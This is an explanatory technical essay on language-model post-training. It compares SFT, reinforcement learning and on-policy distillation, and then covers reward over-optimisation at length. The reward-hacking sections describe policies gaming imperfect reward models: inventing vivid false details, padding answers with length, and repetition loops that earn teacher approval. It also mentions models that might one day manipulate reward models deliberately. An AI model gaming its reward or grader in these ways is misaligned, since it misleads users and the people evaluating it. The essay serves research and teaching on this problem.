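In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the rules of a task change after training. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts both text and images. In one task, the model had to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model navigated streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rules.

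| Accuracy under the new rules | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The model seems to have kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, which would explain the fall from 80.8% to 1.3%. SFT clearly did harm here, but reinforcement learning brought only small gains on the card game. The title's claim that "SFT memorizes" is also too broad to draw from SFT on a single rule. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) treats the difference partly as a data problem and tries to narrow it by filtering the SFT examples. Chu and colleagues themselves used SFT before reinforcement learning, because it made the model's output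 format stable enough for the later training to work.

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by SFT and some by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all their old abilities, while those trained by SFT lost a good deal. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with sharp drops on the unrelated benchmarks.

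The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the retrained model, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models.

The digit experiment shows why the methods differ. The model had to classify a digit as odd or even, and any even digit was a correct response to an even one. Reinforcement learning rewarded every correct response, so the model could keep producing the correct responses it was already most likely to give. SFT trained it on arbitrary correct labels, which often meant changing its responses for no benefit. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they used SFT to train a model on answers from one that had gone through reinforcement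 learning, it matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. So reinforcement learning did better because it reached a solution close to the original model, and distillation can transfer that solution to another model.

Keeping a model close to its original behaviour is hard, however, even when it trains on its own answers. Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on a model's own answers, which should have left it unchanged on average, but every practical learning rate made it worse at following instructions. The researchers suggest that each batch differs slightly, by chance, from the model's average behaviour, so training on it changes the model, and the remaining answers then no longer quite match how the model behaves.

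### A score for every token

Reinforcement learning gets little information from each answer. If a model writes 1,000 tokens and a program marks the result right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit and does not show which step went wrong. A person's choice between two answers also carries at most one bit. In distillation, a teacher model can supply a probability for every token.

On-policy distillation uses those probabilities to score the student's own text. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

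$$r_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $\pi$ is the student. In the Australian example, the student gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.75 and the teacher gave it 0.04, so writing "Sydney" earns a reward of −2.93. "Canberra", which the student gave 0.25 and the teacher 0.95, earns +1.34. The student then updates its probabilities as in reinforcement learning.

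On-policy distillation is very close to RLHF. If developers remove the reward from RLHF's objective and use the teacher as the reference model, they get the objective of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab notes that this can be a one-line change to existing code.

On-policy distillation also takes much less compute than reinforcement learning if a suitable teacher exists. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from Qwen3's developers for a small model that started at 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800.

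In the lab's test, SFT on 400,000 prompts brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 60% on AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then took it to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by SFT alone would take around 2 million prompts and at least 9 times as much computation, or about 30 times as much if the computation used to generate the teacher's answers is included. But it extrapolated the SFT figure from a trend and did not run that training. The ten-point gain is also only three AIME problems.

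In another experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison, the lab's researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the starting model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation, though the teacher first had to be trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers describe reinforcement learning as a search for strategies that work, and distillation as a quick way to teach a strategy once the search has found it.

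### Forward and reverse KL

SFT on a teacher's answers minimises the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, where $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $\pi$ is the student's. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q)$. The choice matters when the student can't match the teacher perfectly, since a perfect match would bring both divergences to zero.

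Suppose a teacher model is explaining the moon landing to a child. It opens with a story about a rocket 49% of the time, a question to the child 49% of the time, and a muddle 2% of the time. A small student model can't learn both good openings well. It can try both and often produce a muddle, or it can use only the story.

| | Story | Question | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
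| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that attempts both | 30% | 30% | 40% | **0.42** | 0.90 |
| Student that settles on the story | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | **0.63** |

Forward KL favours the student that attempts both, because it heavily penalises giving low probability to anything the teacher often writes. Reverse KL heavily penalises writing things the teacher rarely would, so it favours the student that tells the story. Most users would prefer that student too, although its answers are less varied.

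RLHF also minimises a reverse KL, because its objective is highest when $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is zero. This helps explain why RLHF makes answers less varied.

The drawback of reverse KL is that the student learns little about good tokens it almost never writes. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, worked out how far one small update moves the probability $p$ of the token the student has just written. The change is roughly proportional to

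$$|r_t|\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

up to a factor of two. If the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.25, its reward for writing it rises from 1.34 to 6.86, but each update moves the probability about 27 times less. The student also writes the word 250 times less often. Forward KL does not have this problem, because the teacher supplies the word.

This is a reason to run SFT on the teacher's answers first. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did so with 200,000 answers and got consistently better results than with on-policy distillation alone. Zhang and colleagues instead switched to forward KL where the student gave too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points on mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 on programming.

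### How on-policy distillation fails

On-policy distillation gets the student used to its own mistakes, but the teacher has to score text that it would never have written. Jiang (2026), in an essay also called *On-Policy Distillation*, says this moves the burden from the student to the teacher. Li and colleagues measured the effect by cutting off a student's long solutions at various points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or more, it became unstable, and the instability started at the ends of the answers.

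Even an excellent teacher may not help a student learn to recover from an error. If the teacher would write "Wait" after the error, the update may make "Wait" more likely, but the teacher then scores the rest of the recorded answer, which continues without correcting the error. Jiang points out that the student is never shown the several steps needed to correct it. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignored melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but did not penalise the wrong final answer because it was predictable from the preceding text.

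In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the training text contains such errors. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter teacher on 904 mathematics problems that the student often failed. The student moved closer to the teacher throughout, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell in all five matched configurations. Accuracy also fell in all three configurations from a second codebase. The same training pipeline raised a weaker model's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% when the researchers did not restrict training to problems it failed.

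The evidence for an actual decline is weaker than the eight-out-of-eight result makes it seem. One of the eight had no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. The test had only 30 problems, and the student's score before distillation varied between 40.0% and 46.7% when the researchers repeated it. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0.0 points. It is safer to conclude that on-policy distillation did not help with these problems than that it reliably does harm.

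A student can also earn good scores for useless text. In Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, some students fell into repetition loops. The teacher gives repeated sentences a high probability because, after several repetitions, another is easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement". In one case they examined, the teacher gave almost no probability to the token the student used to end its answers, so training suppressed that token without teaching the student another way to stop. Thinking Machines Lab had described the reverse-KL reward as "unhackable" because a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher gives a high probability. That is true, but after a page of repetition, the high-probability behaviour may be more repetition.

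Fu and colleagues found that simple technical problems further weakened on-policy distillation. When the two models split the same text into different tokens, the student loses reward for writing text that the teacher would have written with other tokens. Their student averaged 28.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, and its teacher averaged 56.0%. Standard on-policy distillation raised the student to 36.4%, and ignoring the mismatched special tokens raised it to 40.7%. Comparing several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each step, instead of only the one the student wrote, raised it to 41.7%, which still closed only about half the original gap.

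Most versions also credit each token only with its own reward and ignore its effect on later tokens. Fu and colleagues show that this biases the updates but makes them much less noisy. In the worst case, their variance grows with the square of the answer's length instead of its fourth power. The simplification is reasonable for long answers, but it is one reason a teacher's hint at "Wait" does not lead to a full correction.

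### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

A student trained to minimise its divergence from a teacher does best when it matches the teacher exactly. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it from its own earlier version, and it lost all its gains. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell just as far. The larger teacher had come from the same training process as the student's earlier version, and its token probabilities were apparently much the same. The student learned to match those probabilities whether or not they produced better answers.

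The same 7-billion-parameter teacher also failed to improve an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter student from its own family. A smaller teacher trained with reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one, but distilling from it closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. A teacher's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what it can teach. The teacher needs to have learned something new and still produce text the student can learn from.

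With RLHF, the limit is instead how well people can judge outputs. Stiennon and colleagues' model beat the human-written summaries, which it could hardly have done by copying them. People can often recognise a better summary than they would write themselves, and the reward model turns their judgements into a score.

A reward model learns to imitate human judgement through supervised learning on recorded choices. RLHF therefore contains a kind of distillation, in which the policy learns from a model that learned from labellers. If the labellers can't tell a true claim from a confident false one, training on their choices won't favour the true one. When a larger language model makes the choices, as it often does in current recipes, RLHF trains the policy on that model's judgement instead of its text. A program that checks a mathematical answer avoids this limit because it doesn't depend on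 anyone's opinion.

Students can also outperform a teacher whose sampled answers are worse than its token probabilities allow. In another of Sriraman and colleagues' experiments, the teacher sampled its tokens so randomly that it solved 0% of a set of school mathematics problems, but a student trained with their method still learned to solve some of them. Random sampling makes a teacher's answers worse without changing which token it assigns the highest probability.

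In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the same model and showed the worked solution only to the one acting as teacher. The other copy learned from the teacher and matched reinforcement learning on competition mathematics while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens. A user's correction could serve a similar purpose to the worked solution.

### Choosing between the methods

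SFT on a teacher's text is a good choice for a small model with a much stronger teacher. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 found that small models reasoned better after training on the large model's answers than after direct reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* also cites evidence that distillation can beat reinforcement learning at this size, although it warns that SFT generalises less well. Distillation probably has the advantage because a small model rarely solves a hard problem by chance, so reinforcement learning has few correct answers to reinforce.

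SFT is also the natural way to add facts the model has never seen. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant on a company's internal documents. The assistant's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing in ordinary chat data gave scores of 36% and 79%, respectively. The researchers then applied on-policy distillation with the original assistant as the teacher, which brought the scores to 41% and 83%. On-policy distillation could therefore repair this kind of damage in products that developers retrain repeatedly.

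On-policy distillation works well when the teacher's token probabilities are available, the student already writes somewhat like the teacher, and the answers aren't very long. It is a poor choice when the student gets nearly everything wrong, or when the teacher is just a larger model trained the same way.

RLHF is worth the expense when no available model behaves as developers want but people can recognise the behaviour they want. If every model explains the moon landing in the style of an encyclopaedia, a model distilled from them will do the same. RLHF can make plainer answers more common, as long as the model sometimes writes one and the people judging the answers prefer it.

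## Reward over-optimisation

A reward model sometimes mispredicts which answers people would prefer. Early in RLHF, these errors do little harm, and the proxy reward (the reward model's score) rises with the true reward (the quality developers want). If training continues, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off and often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual course of training against a fixed reward model. Training past the point where the true reward starts to fall is called reward over-optimisation.

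Reward over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, though this wording dates from 1996.

### Why an accurate reward model fails

Suppose a model asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old has three possible answers. One reads like an encyclopaedia. One is plain and accurate. The third is plain too, but adds a dog that the astronauts found asleep in a crater. The reward model has learned from labellers' choices that simple, vivid stories win, and the dog makes the story more vivid. (The numbers are invented.)

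| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain, with a dog | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

This reward model would look accurate in a test on the reference model's answers. When two sampled answers differ, it ranks them correctly 95% of the time, because all its mistakes involve an answer that turns up once in 100 samples. But the KL-penalised solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. At $\beta=0.25$, the factor is 55 for the plain answer and 2,981 for the dog.

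| | Encyclopaedic | Plain | Dog | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.0% | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 95% |
| $\beta=1$ | 43.7% | 51.6% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.47 | 83% |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 20.0% | 64.2% | 15.8% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 49% |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 1.5% | 34.9% | 63.6% | 1.62 | −0.29 | 2% |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces encyclopaedic answers with plain ones, and the model improves. With a weak penalty, most of the probability that encyclopaedic answers lose goes to the dog, and the model ends up worse than it started. The reward model is the same in every row, but its accuracy collapses because training has changed which answers it has to rank.

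The turning point follows from the formula for the solution. As the penalty weakens, the mean true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, measured on the policy's current answers:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\mathrm{true}}]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(r_{\mathrm{true}},\,r)$$

The covariance between proxy and true reward is positive when answers with an above-average proxy reward also tend to have an above-average true reward. It is 0.19 for the reference model, falls to zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.63, where the true reward peaks at 0.51, and is −0.14 at $\beta=0.5$.

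A real language model can give far more than three answers, so a reward model has many more chances to overrate a rare one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes these errors to compression. A reward model reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities to one number, so very different answers can get the same score, and easily detected features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate that score. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where those features are least reliable as signs of quality.

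### Measuring over-optimisation without people

To track how the true reward rises and falls, researchers need many human judgements of a policy's answers at each of many points in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model instead of human judges. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and it stayed fixed throughout.

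The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

They optimised the policy in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's weights alone, but the kept answers still follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence between the two distributions depends only on $n$:

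$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Keeping the best of 4 gives a divergence of 0.64, and keeping the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the square root of the KL divergence, $d$, because reward had risen roughly in proportion to it in Bai and colleagues' runs. With the initial policy's gold reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

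The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward first rises, and $b$ sets how strongly errors then reduce it. The gold reward peaks where the formula's slope is zero.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
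| Distance at which the gain has vanished | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With invented coefficients of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ peaks at a KL divergence of 4, or keeping the best of about 148 answers. The gain would vanish at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million answers per prompt, so a developer using best-of-$n$ is unlikely to get that far. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, its gain peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and is gone by 55.

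Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at very small distances, where its slope is infinite, but the other forms they tried fitted worse.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same gain or the same loss. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

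### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $a$ fitted reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. The distance at which the gold reward peaks depends exponentially on $a/b$, so small changes in $b$ have a large effect. If $a$ stays at 1 and $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, and the gold reward there rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

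More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones didn't help. Larger reward models generally improved faster above the threshold but did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it, a result that contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

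Making the policy larger had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

They used two of the standard kinds of Goodhart's law to explain the curves. The milder kind, called regressional, comes from random error. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but choosing higher-scoring answers still helps, so this kind of noise can't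 explain why the gold reward falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern holds for ordinary answers but fails for unusual ones. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep adding points for length even after extra words stop helping. In other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better. The dog is the same sort of error, because vividness stops being a good sign once the model starts inventing things.

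### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it is an idealised substitute for people. It always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas InstructGPT's labellers often disagreed. It also has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident answers, making the policy more confident raises the gold reward, which counts as an improvement in the experiment.

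The gold model only approximates the labellers, who can themselves be misled. Gao and colleagues say their setup captures the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, but not between the labels and what people want. The real peak could therefore come earlier than the measured one.

They used one set of prompts and mostly default PPO settings, though they saw similar-looking curves in a second environment, WebGPT. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned against extrapolating the formulas to models that could. The general shape of the curves is probably more reliable than any particular peak.

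### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

In the three-answer example, a strong enough KL penalty prevents over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not give a better policy at a given KL divergence from the starting model: it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. In effect, the penalty stopped training early. They cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

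Stopping early is still useful, but a penalty can stop optimisation early only if the penalty for moving far enough to exploit an error exceeds the reward the error adds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether this condition holds depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential distribution.

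Suppose the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, so that one in every $T^2$ of the reference model's answers is overrated by at least $T$ points. Errors of at least 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million answers. A policy could write such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the reference model. Its mean proxy reward would rise by about 100 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.13. With errors of a million points, it could gain 1,000 points by writing one such answer in every 1,000, at a divergence of 0.02. However large the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is, some errors are large enough for the gain in proxy reward to exceed the penalty. The policy's true quality hardly changes, because it writes nearly all its answers as before.

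This can't happen with normally distributed errors, because they are light-tailed. A one-in-100-million error is only about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the first policy would gain about 0.06 points of proxy reward for the same divergence of 0.13, so at $\beta=1$ the penalty would exceed the gain.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several reward models by searching for text with extreme scores, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

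Light tails alone don't prevent over-optimisation, though. In the three-answer example, no error is larger than 3 points, so the tail is as light as it can be, yet the true reward falls below zero at $\beta=0.25$ because the error is on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues' result rules out one way for a KL penalty to fail completely, but developers still have to choose $\beta$ without knowing where the true reward peaks.

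### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest. The idea is that separately trained reward models will give similar scores to an ordinary answer and different scores to a strange one.

Suppose a second reward model agrees with the first about the two ordinary answers but gives the dog 0. Taking the lower of the two scores for each answer raises the mean true reward at $\beta=0.25$ from −0.29 to 0.96, because the policy now nearly always writes the plain answer. If the second reward model instead gives the dog 1.8, the mean true reward rises only to 0.10. An ensemble like this works when its members make different mistakes, but reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labellers are likely to share many mistakes.

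Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues reported soon afterwards that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Some reward hacking remains because an ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members have learned.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods over-optimise in much the same way as PPO. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policy contains an implied reward, learned from the same limited comparisons a reward model would be trained on.

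They had no gold model, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. This is surprising because the methods never sample answers during training. A likely reason is that DPO can make both answers in a labelled pair less probable, and the lost probability can go to answers no labeller has seen.

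Models with fewer parameters or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Policy size seems to matter more in DPO than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under these methods. The two findings may be compatible, because the policy in DPO also acts as an implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust.

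### How far the comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified model in which each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution.

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, and says nothing about any others. Even a policy that always chose the best of $N$ answers would gain, on average, no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards. The KL divergence sets another limit. A policy that may move only $K$ away from the reference model can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however much its developers know. Together these give

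$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of this order, even when the labels are noisy.

Developers should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 units for every tenfold increase. A policy that diverges less than this misses some of the available improvement, while one that diverges more is optimised beyond what the comparisons can support.

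The same formula implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach on new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which was not distinguishable from the $\sqrt{\log M}$ result in their test. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was the better fit when the labels had no noise.

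There is good evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact form. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would reach the same peaks. The theory also assumes that developers choose in advance which answers to compare, regardless of their quality. Comparing a trained policy's own answers breaks that assumption, and might work better.

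### Retraining the reward model each round

If a reward model fails because training has produced answers unlike those it learned from, the obvious remedy is to label some of the new answers and retrain the reward model on them. In the moon example, labellers would rarely see the dog among the reference model's answers, but after training at $\beta=0.5$ they would see it in about one answer in six. They could then reject it, and the next reward model would learn not to reward it.

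Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

so retraining adds $b\,d\log k$. The benefit acts only on the error that grows with distance. Ordinary noise, which lowers $a$, costs as much as before.

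Taken literally, the formula also implies that $k$ rounds, each stopped at its peak, would give $k$ times the gain of one round. That could not continue for long, because $a$ should shrink as the policy improves and there is less left to gain.

Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with a simulated gold model. Over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.

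They also compared ways of starting each round. Going back to the original policy and training it on the latest reward model was the most robust, presumably because the policy didn't carry over errors it had learned from earlier reward models. But this left the policy less room to optimise. Bai and colleagues also started afresh each week, but a company that keeps updating its latest deployed model gives up this protection.

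### Fresh feedback at the point of failure

Retraining on a fixed schedule can come after the policy has already got worse. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) instead trained against a proxy until an expert's scores started to fall, then collected new feedback from the expert, updated the proxy and resumed training. They chose tasks for which no program can check the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models acted as the experts, writing a detailed assessment of each answer before scoring it.

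Training directly on the expert's scores showed how much improvement was possible. It raised the scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. Even with these scores, the answers lost their variety as training continued, so the researchers stopped it manually.

A copy of the weaker model, prompted to grade its own kind of work, then replaced the expert. Training with this grader achieved 8% of the possible improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans before over-optimisation set in, usually within a few hundred steps. The step at which it set in varied between runs that differed only in random seed, so developers can't find it once and reuse it.

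Early stopping therefore needs regular checks. In their first set of methods, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert assessments every 50 steps and continued only if the score had not dropped significantly, because an over-optimised policy was hard to repair. These checks and the choice between possible proxies used most of their budget for expert feedback.

The simplest way to update the proxy was to rewrite its grading instructions using the expert's comments. For the stories, this captured up to 35% of the possible improvement with about 3,000 assessments, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, but almost all the benefit came from the first update. For the plans, the rewritten instructions did no better than the original prompt.

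Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's written assessments worked much better. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and the full improvement with 3 times fewer. For the plans, it achieved the full improvement with 10 times fewer. These proxies were robust enough that the researchers could update them at fixed intervals of a few hundred steps, without waiting for problems to appear.

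The written comments seem to have been essential. Ye and Benton trained another proxy on the same number of assessments but kept only the scores. Each update made this proxy agree with the expert again, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. A proxy trained on the comments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. A comment that the ending is predictable gives the reward model something to look for in new stories, and a score of 60 provides very little of that information.

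Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Their experts were language models too, so the experiments don't show how well the methods would work with human experts, who may disagree with each other and tire after a few dozen assessments. Thousands of detailed human assessments would still be expensive.

### Forecasting the effect of a repair

Developers often repair a reward model directly, for example by adding a length penalty, but learn whether the repair worked only after another training run. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the result from the current policy's answers.

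They used the same covariance rule that locates the peak in the three-answer example. If $f$ is a feature such as the number of headings and $\Delta r$ is the change in an answer's reward, the average amount of that feature should change by

$$\Delta\mathbb{E}[f]\approx\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\,\Delta r)$$

where the covariance is across different answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ reflects how far training goes. A developer needs about 16 sampled answers per prompt and their scores under both reward models.

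To test the rule, Wang and colleagues made eight altered versions of a reward model, which gave more or less reward for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against each version and against an unaltered control, from six starting points, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed their forecasts beforehand. With two of the altered versions, answers grew until many hit the length limit, and the planned analysis excluded both versions.

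For the other six, the forecast predicted a clear direction for 20 feature changes, and all 20 went that way. It explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps. A simpler forecast, based on how much the score drops when someone deletes a feature from an answer, explained 50%. Almost all the difference between the two forecasts came from length. Answers with more headings also tend to be longer, so rewarding headings makes answers longer too. Deleting headings from a finished answer doesn't reveal this effect.

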